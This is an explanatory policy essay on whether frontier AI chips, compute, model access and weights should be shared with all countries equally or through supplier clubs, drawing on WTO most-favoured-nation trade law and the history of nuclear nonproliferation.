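# Equal access or exclusive clubs: how frontier AI could be shared between countries

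## What can be shared, and two ways of sharing it

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them, so almost every other country gets its frontier AI from abroad. The two countries also dominate compute, the computing power (mostly specialised chips in data centres) that trains and runs AI models. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a study of how other states might cope with their dependence, puts the American and Chinese share of compute for frontier AI at about ninety per cent.

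The leading countries therefore have to decide whether to offer chips, compute and models to all states on the same terms or only to a group they choose. Governments faced a similar choice over trade, civil nuclear power, advanced computers and satellite communications, and they did not all make the same decision.

### Five forms of access

"Access to frontier AI" can mean at least five things. A country can buy chips, rent compute in a foreign data centre, use a model through its developer's servers, hold the model's weights (the trained parameters needed to run it), or test a model before its release. For any bargain between states, it matters who controls what is shared after the deal, whether the supplier can take it back, and whether it is what economists call rival, meaning that one user's share leaves less for others.

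| Form of access | Who controls it | Can the supplier withdraw it? | Does one user's share reduce another's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | The buyer, after delivery | Hardly, though the supplier can refuse the next order | Yes |
| Rented compute | The data-centre operator and the governments with power over it | Yes | Yes |
| Use through servers | The developer and its government | Yes, within days | Only through the compute that each request takes up |
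| Weights | Anyone who has a copy | No | No |
| Testing before release | The developer, sometimes its government | Future tests, yes; what testers have learned, no | Barely, though a head start is worth less when many have it |

Chips are the most ordinary good on the list. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study of how hardware can be used to regulate AI, points out that whoever has a chip can stop others from using it, if only by disconnecting the network or the power. A chip running one customer's calculation also cannot run another's at the same time. US law reflects this by capping chip exports to China, which would be pointless for something anyone could copy. Under a January 2026 rule, described in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, exporters must show that the processing power they send will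 not exceed half of what goes to customers in the United States.

Once chips have been delivered, the seller has little technical control over them. NVIDIA, the largest designer of AI chips, says in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its chips have no remote off-switch and should not have one, though it has an obvious commercial interest in saying so. The law can still restrict how chips are used after export. A US rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant compute to Chinese-owned companies. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), the rule also covers changes of use long after the original export. However, *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, calls it indisputable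 that chips are reaching unauthorised countries. It judges remote location checks affordable and useful for generating leads, but with serious shortcomings. Even a good location check only shows where a chip is and cannot turn it off.

A customer who rents compute never holds the chip. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) describes how this lets the provider verify customers, keep records of their use, protect the models on its machines and cut off anyone who breaks the rules. That makes renting easier to adjust than a sale, because a provider can refuse one customer or one use without stopping a whole country's imports. Renting also gave Chinese firms a way to use chips they could not import. BIS (2026), the US export-control agency, presented the November rule as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipment.

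Using a model through a company's servers gives the supplier even more control. The broadcaster TRT World describes the connection as monitored, rate-limited and revocable, since the weights never leave the provider. Woodward and Rogoyski stress that such access can end in days, without notice and usually without any contractual remedy, as allied users of the US developer Anthropic's strongest models learned in June 2026. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats, do middle powers have agency?* (2026) warns that siding with a superpower does not guarantee access to the most advanced models in a crisis. A chip shortage could also limit access. A model does not wear out with use, but every answer takes chip time, so someone would have to decide whose requests go first.

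Weights are the opposite case. Copying them costs almost nothing, one holder's copy doesn't diminish another's, and a supplier can't recall them. The recipient can retrain the model or remove its safety features. Weights give a recipient more independence than any other form of sharing, which is why producers of closed models are most reluctant to share them.

Even so, weights are of little use without hardware, so states with the same right to use published weights differ greatly in their ability to do so. The Chinese company Moonshot AI recommends at least sixty-four accelerator chips working together to run Kimi K3, its July 2026 open-weight model (one whose parameters are published). *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which favours wide distribution of weights, concedes that the vast majority of nations can neither train nor host frontier models.

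*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes, as a compromise, a partnership in which the United States and its allies would jointly train a model and share it in one of two ways. Users in member countries could query the model directly, or a licensed body in each country could receive the weights and run the model for local users. The second option gives members more control over the model but creates more places from which a thief could copy it.

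Unlike the other forms of sharing, testing before release gives a government knowledge. A government that examines a model early learns what it can do and gains time to repair its own networks before attackers get the same tool. Most of the benefit therefore depends on how early a government gets access compared with others. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence institute RUSI, describes a US executive order of June 2026 under which the US government gets a voluntary first look, ahead of any "trusted partner".

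### Same terms for all, or the producers choose

Under nondiscriminatory access, every eligible state gets the same terms, regardless of its alliances. The best-known example is the most-favoured-nation (MFN) rule in world trade, a treaty duty to give every member the best terms given to any country. A supplier club is a group of states that produce a technology and agree on who can buy it and on what conditions. It may treat its members equally, but it is still a club because outsiders can join or get supplies only if the producers agree.

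*Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, by Thompson and Verdier, explains why a leading country might limit itself to one offer for everybody. In the paper's model, a founding state wants others to accept some restraint and has to make it worth their while. A single offer must be generous enough for the state that finds compliance hardest, so every other state receives more than it would have settled for. Thompson and Verdier call this excess the member surplus. Separate deals avoid it, but the founder then has to negotiate and police each one.

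In an invented example, three states need benefits worth at least 1, 2 and 9 to join. A uniform offer must give each of them 9, which costs the founder 27. Tailored deals cost 1 + 2 + 9 = 12, so the uniform offer gives members a surplus of 15. If each agreement also costs *T* to negotiate and maintain, the uniform offer costs 27 + *T* and tailored deals cost 12 + 3*T*, so tailored deals are cheaper when *T* is below 7.5. The founder could also leave out the state that needs 9 and make a uniform offer to the other two, which costs only 4 + *T*.

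Thompson and Verdier conclude that obligations that apply equally to everyone tend to be shallow, while demanding ones come with side deals or exclusion. This suggests that an AI arrangement would be hard to make both universal and strict. However, their model assumes a founder who can make take-it-or-leave-it offers, which fits a technology with one leader better than one with two. The downside of a generous offer also depends on what the founder shares. Chips given to one state are unavailable to others, whereas an extra copy of a model's weights costs almost nothing to make but could be misused.

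Conditional access falls between the two models. Any state may have the technology if it accepts stated duties, such as inspections or security standards. "Equal" can then mean equal for everyone or equal only for those who accept the conditions, and a government shut out under the second meaning may not feel equally treated. Kenya and Japan would also face different costs in meeting the same requirement for very secure data centres.

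Conditional access can become a club in practice while still being called conditional. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether an outsider that meets the published conditions gets in even when the producers would rather it did not. The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had elements of both. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarised its aim as access for destinations "willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations". Yet the rule also sorted countries into tiers, with eighteen close allies at the top, and good security alone would not have made a country a close ally. Some conditions also concern loyalty more than safety, such as the limits on cooperation with China that the United Arab Emirates accepted in return for American chips.

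### Free-riding, and access as a reward

Any arrangement to contain a dangerous technology has to deal with free-riding, where a country benefits from others' efforts without doing its share. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) examines this problem in climate policy using a simple model. In the model, a country acting alone counts only the damage it suffers itself. With ten countries of equal size, each counts a tenth of the harm its emissions do and makes a tenth of the effort that would be best for all. Voluntary coalitions barely help, because each member has to do more as the coalition grows, which makes it more tempting to leave and benefit from the others' efforts. Only coalitions of two or three countries are stable in the model.

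AI security is similar in some ways. A state that guards its data centres, screens cloud customers and turns away suspicious buyers bears the cost itself, but much of the protection goes to everyone else.

Nordhaus's remedy is a club whose members pay dues for a benefit. It needs something worth sharing, a net gain for each member, a way to exclude or penalise outsiders with little loss to members, and a membership that nobody wants to leave. Nobody can shut a country out of a stable climate, so Nordhaus had to add a tariff on outsiders' imports as a penalty. With AI, suppliers can withhold the benefit itself (chips, rented compute and the use of served models) with little loss to themselves, so they can offer access to states that accept inspections or security rules. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis include this exchange of access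 for joining common safety standards among the reasons a leading state might share.

The reward is worth only as much as its advantage over what a state can get outside the arrangement. Woodward and Rogoyski report that some states treat Chinese open-weight models as insurance against American leverage, and each good open release makes the American offer less valuable. Weights are also a poor reward for continued good behaviour, because once the supplier hands them over, it can withhold only the next version.

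The power to withdraw access gives a supplier more leverage over its customers in the short run, but it also makes them reluctant to depend on that access, so the supplier can lose them in the long run. The United States long kept the ability to deny others its GPS satellite navigation signal. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that this possibility alone drove allies and rivals to build their own systems, including Europe's Galileo, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars.

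### Four tests

Regimes for wheat, uranium and satellites have little in common on the surface. Four tests make them comparable.

An arrangement is stable if it lasts with its main rules and main members intact. Its office and annual meeting can continue after those are gone, so better evidence of stability is whether it survives a shock, such as a change of government or the arrival of a new producer. The Diffusion Rule failed at its first such shock, a change of US administration. In May 2025, before the rule's main duties took effect, the new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

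Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to states or groups that did not have it. The number of new holders is a useful first measure, but how they acquired the capability matters more. A weapon built with technology supplied under the arrangement counts against the arrangement's terms of access, while one built with stolen or home-grown technology shows the limits of withholding technology. Delaying proliferation counts as a partial success. The evidence is incomplete because the most successful smuggling goes unrecorded. CSET, for example, was certain that chips were being smuggled but could not say how many.

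Speeches are weak evidence that excluded states feel resentment, because complaining takes little effort. Actions that require real effort or sacrifice are much stronger evidence. An excluded state might build a substitute like Galileo, found a rival organisation, or refuse to cooperate on something else the suppliers want. It might also try hard to join, which is a sign that exclusion hurt but that the arrangement still had something to offer.

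Defection means breaking an arrangement's rules while a member, or leaving to escape them. It includes forbidden sales, secret programmes and formal withdrawals. An absence of defection proves little, however, if the rules required little that members would not have done anyway. Thompson and Verdier's argument suggests that rules written for everyone will often be like this.

### Why the cases do not compare cleanly

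Governments tend to form supplier clubs around technologies they already fear, and to extend equal treatment to goods like textiles and cars. A simple comparison of the two regimes would therefore make open access look safer than it is and clubs look more dangerous, because the goods themselves differ in risk. The comparison can also be biased in favor of clubs. They are easiest to form when few states can make the technology, and such a technology might have spread slowly even without a club.

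The same problem arises among members. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen*, asked whether states keep treaties because the commitment binds them or because of the conditions that led them to sign. If those conditions explain it, a good compliance record mostly shows that the treaty attracted states that did not want to break it. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain, so evidence of screening does not show that the commitment had no effect. That seems right, but it does not settle how large each effect is.

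More data has not settled the question. *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, looks at thirteen statistical studies of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states have renounced nuclear weapons. The studies disagree about the treaty's effect, and CSIS asks whether statistics can isolate it at all. Scores on the four tests cannot isolate a regime's effect any better, because there are only a handful of regimes to compare. Changes within a single case are more informative, because the technology stays roughly the same while the terms of access shift. Such cases can show what buyers did after suppliers tightened their rules, or where a new nuclear power got its equipment.

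## Equal treatment in world trade

States have tried equal treatment for longer in world trade than in any other field. The central provision is the most-favoured-nation rule, in Article I of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Twenty-three governments concluded the agreement in 1947, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) took it over in 1995. Most trade in goods still takes place under the rule, but the United States, which did more than any other country to create the system, now wants to change the rule.

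### How Article I works

The general rule, in the first paragraph of Article I, covers customs duties and other charges on imports and exports, the way officials collect them, border formalities, and internal taxes and regulations on traded goods. The WTO's *General Most-Favoured-Nation Treatment*, a guide to how governments and panels have read the article, describes, for example, a dispute over Spain's duties on coffee. The panel (roughly the trade system's trial court) held that the rule applies even to tariffs that a country has never promised to limit.

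Within that scope, a member that gives "any advantage, favour, privilege or immunity" to one country's product must give it "immediately and unconditionally" to the like product of every other member. This duty applies even if the favoured country is outside the agreement. The article also covers exports, which it describes as goods "destined for" another country. Trade negotiators mostly argue about imports, but exports matter more for AI because the leading countries are the sellers.

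Suppose Canada charges a 20 per cent tariff on bicycles. Each year it imports $60 million worth from Japan, $30 million from Italy and $10 million from Vietnam. Japan offers to cut its duty on Canadian timber if Canada lowers the bicycle tariff to 10 per cent, and Canada agrees. Article I then obliges Canada to charge 10 per cent on Italian and Vietnamese bicycles too, although neither country offered anything. If imports stay the same, the duty bill falls by $10 million, but only $6 million of that is on Japanese bicycles, with $3 million on Italian and $1 million on Vietnamese.

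The rule protects Japan in a way a private deal would not, because any better rate Canada gives Italy goes to Japan as well. Without it, Canada could agree a 5 per cent rate with Italy the following year, and the rate Japan negotiated would lose much of its value.

Equal treatment applies only to products that count as alike. Germany's 1904 trade treaty with Switzerland lowered the duty on certain cattle reared at least 300 metres above sea level and grazed for a month each year at 800 metres or more. These conditions excluded cattle from flatter countries. The Spanish coffee panel rejected a similar division and treated the different types of unroasted coffee as like products.

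The meaning of "unconditionally" has also been disputed. In 1952 a panel found against Belgium, which had exempted goods from a levy if they came from a country with a family-allowance system like its own. Later panels have accepted some conditions that do not discriminate by origin, but it is still unclear which conditions are allowed. The answer would matter a good deal for AI, because a supplier that sold chips only to countries with approved security laws would be treating countries differently based on their laws, much as Belgium did.

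### Who pays for a concession to everyone

The preamble to the *General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT 1947)* commits governments both to reciprocal deals and to ending discrimination. These aims conflict, because Italy and Vietnam in the example have little reason to give anything in return for what they get anyway.

For most of its early history, the United States avoided the problem by making equal treatment conditional. *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026), a US government paper that argues for changing the rule, recounts this history. Under the 1778 treaty between the United States and France, a privilege that the United States granted to a third country in exchange for a concession passed to France only if France made the same concession. In 1787 John Jay, who ran US foreign affairs, thought it unjust that the Dutch should get for nothing what France had obtained "at a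 great price". The United States moved to unconditional treatment in 1923.

GATT negotiators dealt with free-riding mainly by choosing whom to bargain with. Under the principal-supplier method, an importing country negotiates each tariff with the main exporter of the product, which has the most to gain from a cut and so the most reason to offer concessions of its own. Canada, for example, would negotiate its bicycle tariff with Japan, and might then ask Italy for a concession in exchange for a cut on a product that Italy dominates. Because many deals take place in the same round, governments can compare what they have given and received overall, and hold back an offer until a country that would benefit from it contributes.

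This works badly when exports are spread thinly. If ten countries each sold Canada $10 million worth of bicycles, each would get only a tenth of the benefit of a tariff cut and would prefer that another country made the concessions in return. *Do Countries Free Ride on MFN?* (Ludema and Mayda, 2009) models this situation and tests the model on American tariffs. It measures concentration by squaring each exporter's share and adding up the squares, which gives 0.46 for the Japanese, Italian and Vietnamese shares above and 0.10 for ten equal exporters. Tariffs were lower where exports were more concentrated, as the model predicts if free-riding holds back the cuts. In a 2013 study of more than thirty WTO members, Ludema and Mayda found a similar pattern, strongest where the importer had the power to push down world prices. They estimated that WTO negotiations had lowered average tariffs by 22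 to 27 per cent compared with what countries would have set without cooperating. Free-riding therefore seems to have reduced the tariff cuts that countries agreed without preventing agreement.

Governments can also hold off on an agreement until enough of them are willing to take on its obligations. The Information Technology Agreement of 1996, which removed tariffs on computers, semiconductors and related goods, took effect only once its participants covered about 90 per cent of world trade in those products. Other WTO members also got the zero tariffs, without having to remove their own. The United States now calls this a serious free-rider problem and prefers closed agreements, like the one on government purchasing, whose benefits go only to governments that sign.

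### The exceptions

Article I has always had exceptions, and later ones have mattered more than those in the original text. The original text allowed certain existing preferences, such as those within the British Commonwealth, within the French Union, and between the United States and Cuba, but limited their size.

Article XXIV permits free-trade areas and customs unions, which also share an external tariff. Members must remove barriers on "substantially all the trade" between them and may not raise barriers to outsiders. In principle, this stops two countries from giving each other preferences on only a handful of products, though the United States complains that many governments never submit their agreements for review or leave out large sectors. Enforcement has been weak, but the exception covers less of world trade than the number of agreements suggests. In 2022, about 23 per cent of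 trade was eligible for preferential tariffs and 17 per cent used them, according to the WTO's *Global Trade Outlook and Statistics* (2026). Firms often skip the paperwork when the general tariff is already low.

The Enabling Clause of 1979 lets rich countries offer lower tariffs to developing countries without extending them to everyone else, and lets developing countries make preferential deals among themselves. Even with better terms, the least developed countries' share of world exports rose only from 1.0 per cent in 2010 to 1.1 per cent in 2024, according to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. Good terms on AI compute might likewise do little for poor countries that lack the electricity or engineers to use it.

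The security exception, Article XXI, lets a member take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security interests if the action relates to nuclear materials, relates to trade in arms or in goods that supply a military, or is taken during war or another emergency in international relations. The countries that promised equal treatment for ordinary goods exempted the most dangerous ones from the beginning. The record of Article I therefore cannot show whether equal access to a weapon-like technology would make it spread.

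### What equal treatment has done for trade

In *Do We Really Know That the WTO Increases Trade?*, Rose (2004) found little evidence that members of GATT and the WTO traded more with each other than a gravity model predicted. Such a model predicts trade between two countries from such things as their size and distance apart, and Rose used it with some fifty years of data on 175 countries. Economists had long assumed that GATT and the WTO had greatly increased trade. Rose did find that trade preferences given by rich countries to poor ones were associated with roughly a doubling of trade.

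Subramanian and Wei (2007) replied that Rose's average combined large differences. In *The WTO Promotes Trade, Strongly but Unevenly*, they accounted for each country's general openness and separated members that had cut tariffs from those that had not. They estimated that the system had increased world trade by about 120 per cent. Most of the gain went to industrial countries, which had negotiated actively. Trade did not increase in sectors that governments had left protected.

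Goldstein, Rivers and Tomz (2007) objected to how Rose had classified countries. Many colonies, newly independent states and provisional members had GATT rights and duties without formal membership, and he had counted them as outsiders. When the three political scientists counted them as participants instead, participation was associated with substantially more trade.

Both replies are convincing about the average effect of membership, but neither can rule out that governments that wanted to trade more were also keener to join. The finding that the gains were uneven is probably more useful. A country that made no concessions could claim every tariff cut, but other countries had chosen which tariffs to cut. Rich countries opened their markets to the industrial goods they sold each other while keeping high barriers on many farm goods and textiles. An equal right to whatever the leading states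 negotiate is worth less to countries that have no say in what is negotiated.

Preferential trade deals may have made the United States less willing to lower its tariffs for everyone. Limão (2006) found that in the Uruguay Round, the negotiations that created the WTO, the United States made smaller tariff cuts on goods that it also imported from preferential partners. He argues that it gave preferences partly in exchange for cooperation on other matters, and that a lower general tariff would have made those preferences less valuable.

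Estevadeordal, Freund and Ornelas (2008) found the opposite in ten Latin American countries between 1990 and 2001. When a country lowered its tariff on a product for a preferred partner, it tended to lower its general tariff on that product afterwards. The effect did not appear in customs unions. Latin American governments started with higher tariffs and were opening their economies anyway. By lowering general tariffs, they could also reduce the waste that arises when importers buy from a more expensive partner only because the tariff on its goods is lower.

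Governments' motives for granting preferences may explain much of the disagreement. If a government mainly wants cheaper imports, a preferential deal can be a step towards opening its market to all countries. If it uses access to reward loyalty or cooperation, it has a reason to keep terms worse for everyone else. American offers of AI access are often rewards of this kind, so Limão's result seems the more relevant warning.

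### The rule under strain since 2025

In April 2025 the United States began setting new tariff rates country by country. Before that, its average MFN tariff was 3.3 per cent, compared with 5 per cent in the EU and 7.5 per cent in China, according to *The World Trade Organization at a Crossroads*. The US government saw the gap as proof that equal treatment had worked against the country. By the end of February 2026 the trade-weighted average US tariff was 13.5 per cent, up 11 percentage points in about a year.

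The WTO estimates that the share of world goods trade on MFN terms fell from about 80 per cent to about 72 per cent over this period. Its breakdown below uses 2024 imports and the tariffs in force at the end of February 2026.

| Treatment at the border | Share of world imports |
|---|---|
| MFN, no duty | 46% |
| MFN, with a duty | 22% |
| Eligible for a preference but paying the MFN rate | 5% |
| Preferential tariff | 16% |
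| Affected by the new tariff actions | 11% |
| Anti-dumping and anti-subsidy duties | 0.4% |

The three MFN rows add up to slightly more than 72 because of rounding. The estimate can change quickly. American tariff actions on 5 April 2025 reduced the share by 4.1 points. On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the legal basis for many of the tariffs, which restored 4.9 points. Four days later, new tariffs under another statute removed 3.4 of those points.

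The figure is a rough measure of equal treatment. It counts trade charged the general tariff rate a country has notified to the WTO, so even a surcharge applied equally to all countries would reduce it. It also does not measure how far other tariffs depart from that rate, so the MFN share did not change when the United States and China agreed to lower their tariffs on each other in May 2025.

Other members have mostly not copied the United States. Among the other economies where the WTO notes significant changes, average tariffs rose by 1.9 percentage points in Ecuador, 1.8 in Canada and 0.8 in China. THISDAYLIVE's *Okonjo-Iweala* (2026) reports that the WTO's head was still citing the 72 per cent figure in October. But the WTO (2026) reported in November that import restrictions introduced since 2009 and still in force covered a record 21.3 per cent of world imports.

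None of the WTO's 166 members has ever left, and more than twenty governments are negotiating to join, according to a speech by a WTO deputy head reproduced in the WTO Center's *WTO remains the foundation of global trade despite growing challenges*. This is good evidence that outsiders value membership, but weaker evidence that the rules constrain members. The United States has remained a member while setting discriminatory tariffs. It has also not paid its dues for 2025 and 2026, which CSIS's *MC14* says shrank the organisation's budget by over 11 per cent.

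The United States also wants to change the most-favored-nation (MFN) rule. In December 2025 it told the WTO that MFN was "unsuitable for this era" because countries' economic systems were growing apart (United States, 2025). It also argued that the rule discourages agreements, because two countries may decide not to lower tariffs for each other if they must lower them for everyone. In a March 2026 paper, it asked whether MFN status could depend on a country's openness and fair competition. One objection, made in a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2025), was that Congress had written the existing principles into US law, which a paper to the WTO could not change.

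In January 2026 the EU submitted its own proposal to re-examine how MFN relates to reciprocity and each member's openness, and to make room for clubs that reserve benefits for participants. The trade-law commentary *It's the End of the World (TO) as We Know it* (2026) describes Washington and Brussels as moving towards a conditional rule, which China opposes. It notes that GATT began as a trade and security arrangement whose members did not want to weaken their alliance. Equal treatment may have lasted so long partly because the main trading powers were allies for decades.

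WTO members are not close to agreeing on a change. In October 2026, they still disagreed on whether to reopen existing rules (WTO, 2026). Substantive negotiations had not resumed in any area by the end of November, according to the WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026). The next ministerial conference is in 2028.

### Whether trade law already covers AI

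Chips are goods, and two GATT rules bear on selling them unequally. Article I forbids giving one destination better export terms than another. Article XI goes further and forbids most export bans and quotas, including those applied through licences, though it allows export taxes. In 1988 a GATT panel applied Article XI to semiconductors. It found that Japan had illegally restricted exports by pressing its chipmakers not to sell abroad below cost and delaying export licences by up to three months.

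China relied on both articles in December 2022, when it complained to the WTO about new US controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment (DS615). It requested consultations, the compulsory first step in a dispute. The United States replied that national security was not a suitable subject for WTO dispute settlement. The case has stayed at the consultation stage, so no panel has ruled on AI chip controls. Aaronson (2025) argues in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* that such controls could breach the norm of non-discrimination, though she notes that trade agreements allow exceptions for national security.

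The outcome would then depend on Article XXI. Governments disagreed for decades on whether a panel could examine a security claim at all. A panel first ruled on this in April 2019, in a case about Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia. It decided that a member may define its own essential security interests but must do so in good faith, and that its measures must be plausibly connected to those interests. It also decided that a panel can determine for itself, as a question of fact, whether there is a war or an emergency in international relations. Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine since 2014 was clearly such an emergency.

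Other governments have found the same test harder to meet. On 9 December 2022, three days before China filed its complaint, panels rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium. They did not accept that global overcapacity in steel was the kind of emergency the exception requires. The United States would have a better argument on chips, because it could rely on the part of the exception that deals with goods supplying a military, since the same processors can run weapons research and commercial chatbots. No panel has settled how far that part applies when most buyers are civilian.

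Even if China won, the ruling might change little. The WTO's appeals body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, because the United States blocked new appointments, so a government that loses can keep the ruling from taking legal force by appealing. In its reform paper, the United States also asks members to agree that the panels that first hear cases should only record that a country has invoked the security exception, without reviewing the claim.

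Rented compute and models used through servers look more like services. The WTO's services agreement has its own MFN rule, but it protects foreign companies that supply services, not customers such as a Kenyan hospital that can't buy access to an American model. The agreement also has no general ban on refusing to export a service, and it has a security exception like the one for goods. The status of model weights is even less clear, because WTO members have never agreed whether a file sent over the internet is a good, a service or something else.

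Trade rules also bind governments rather than companies. If an American developer decides on its own to serve Japan and not Brazil, Brazil has no obvious WTO claim. It would need to show that the US government was behind the decision. Existing law therefore covers chips fairly well in principle, but it covers remote access poorly and a company's own choice of customers hardly at all.

### An MFN clause for AI access

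If the leading AI states nevertheless signed a treaty with a clause like Article I, any access that a government granted or authorised for one member would have to go to all members. A supplier would then have to judge each grant by the least trusted member that would receive it.

In a hypothetical example, a supplier is considering access for one close ally and twenty other states. Sharing weights with the ally is worth 10 to the supplier in money and goodwill and carries a security risk valued at 2, for a net gain of 8. Sharing them with each of the other states would bring 0.5 and add a risk of 1. Access through servers, which the supplier can monitor and withdraw, has half the value of sharing weights and two-fifths of the risk.

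| Form of access | Net gain from the ally | Net gain from each other state | Net gain if all twenty-one get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 8 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Use through servers | 4.2 | −0.15 | 1.2 |

Without the clause, the supplier gives weights to its ally and nothing to the other states. Under the clause, sharing weights would mean sharing them with everyone, and the harm would outweigh the benefit, so the supplier offers everyone the use of its servers instead. Twenty states gain access, but the ally gets less than it would have without the clause. If the risk of serving each outsider were 0.5 instead of 0.4, the supplier's net benefit would fall to −0.8 and it would refuse everyone, which the clause allows.

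The clause would therefore encourage suppliers to offer access they can take back rather than share model weights. Suppliers would also be strongly tempted to draw product distinctions like the German one for mountain cattle. A supplier could give its ally a "defence edition" of a model and insist that the ordinary edition was a different product. Early testing would lose much of its value if every government got it at the same time.

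Chips are scarce as well as risky, so the clause could promise equal terms but not equal quantities. The phrase "the same terms" doesn't specify which way of dividing the chips counts as equal. Under trade law, countries are supposed to divide quotas roughly as trade would have divided them without the limit. For AI chips, that rule would favour countries that already have large data centres. Dividing the chips by population would favour India and Nigeria, and auctioning them would favour the Gulf states.

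Free-riding would return in a more dangerous form than in trade. If Brazil accepted burdensome inspections in exchange for compute and Kenya received the same compute without them, Kenya would benefit from Brazil's concession without making its own, and the inspections would protect less. The obvious answer is Jay's, which is to give Kenya the same privilege in return for an equal concession. A conditional clause would give up some equality, but it would let outsiders see the terms and hold the supplier to them. It would also revive the question of what counts as an equal concession, since a promise to inspect data centres means little from a country that has none.

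As in Thompson and Verdier's model, a founder might also respond by keeping the treaty small, which would turn it into a supplier club. But the clause would strengthen the supplier's bargaining position in some negotiations. The supplier could truthfully tell a government holding out for better terms that any improvement would have to go to everyone, so states would have less reason to delay signing.

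Equal access to AI would be much harder to enforce than equal treatment in trade. A WTO member that suffers discrimination can threaten to raise its own tariffs, because every country has a market that somebody wants to sell to. Most countries have no frontier AI to withhold, so they would have to retaliate with something else, such as minerals, sites for data centres or access to their consumers. A country with little of any of these would have to trust the supplier to keep its word. A security exception on the American model would weaken even that promise, because the supplier alone would decide when the exception applied.

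## Civil nuclear access in return for inspections

Trade law never guaranteed equal access to nuclear technology, because GATT's security exception covers nuclear materials. Governments had to agree on separate terms, which took more than twenty years. Under the terms most of them accepted, a state can have reactors, fuel and training for civil use if it gives up nuclear weapons and lets inspectors check. This is the best-known case of conditional access, and several proposals for sharing AI are modelled on it.

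Civil and military nuclear programs use much of the same equipment. A power reactor turns part of its uranium fuel into plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can separate for new fuel or for a bomb. An enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or weapon material, depending on how far it concentrates the uranium isotope that splits most easily. A supplier therefore can't provide a complete civil nuclear industry without also providing equipment that can make weapon material.

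### From the Baruch Plan to Atoms for Peace

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to large reactors, and would license and inspect all other nuclear activities. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. Baruch also wanted guaranteed punishment for violators, which the permanent members of the Security Council could not veto.

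The two sides could not agree on who should act first. The Soviet Union, three years away from its first bomb, wanted the United States to destroy its weapons before the details of control were settled, which would have disarmed the Americans before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. It also refused to give up its veto. The American timetable would have opened Soviet mines and laboratories to inspectors while the United States still had the bomb. The UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could go no further without Soviet consent.

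Congress had meanwhile chosen secrecy, and a law of August 1946 ended nuclear cooperation even with Britain, which had helped develop the wartime bomb. The American monopoly lasted four years, until the Soviet Union tested a weapon in 1949. Britain tested its own in 1952.

President Eisenhower took the opposite approach in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953. He proposed an international agency that would receive nuclear material from the leading powers and put it to civil use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, but it never stored or distributed much nuclear fuel. Most help went directly from supplier to customer in the form of research reactors, fuel and training.

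For *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Fuhrmann collected more than 2,000 bilateral civil nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that suppliers' political interests, such as strengthening friendly governments, were a much better explanation for which countries got help than concern about proliferation. Civil nuclear technology became widely available in these years, but suppliers did not offer it to everyone on the same terms.

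### What the treaty exchanges

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It divides its members into the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) and all the others.

| Articles | The five nuclear-weapon states | All other members |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | Must not pass on weapons or help others to build them | Must not build or acquire weapons |
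| III | Need not accept inspections themselves | Must accept safeguards on all their civil nuclear material |
| IV | Have a right to civil nuclear energy "without discrimination" | Have the same right |
| VI | Must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament | Have the same duty, but no nuclear weapons to give up |

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives Mexico and the United States the same right to civil nuclear technology, but only Mexico must forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspections. Article VI, which commits members to pursue negotiations on disarmament, was supposed to make this inequality temporary, but it sets no deadline. India, which refused to join, has always objected that the treaty permanently privileges the countries that tested nuclear weapons early.

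Article IV is also weaker than a most-favoured-nation clause. It recognises a right to develop nuclear energy and calls for the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge, but it doesn't oblige a supplier that sells a reactor to Japan to sell one to Egypt. It also doesn't specify whether the right extends to enrichment and reprocessing. Members have generally claimed that it does, which lets a state get close to building a weapon while obeying the rules. Article X then allows that state to withdraw on three months' notice.

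For some years, staying outside the treaty had an advantage. Verdier (2008) points out in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* that exporters could supply a non-member that accepted safeguards only on the plant being supplied, while a member had to open its whole civil programme to inspection. The United States and the Soviet Union, which dominated the supply of nuclear fuel, ended this advantage by demanding full safeguards from non-members too.

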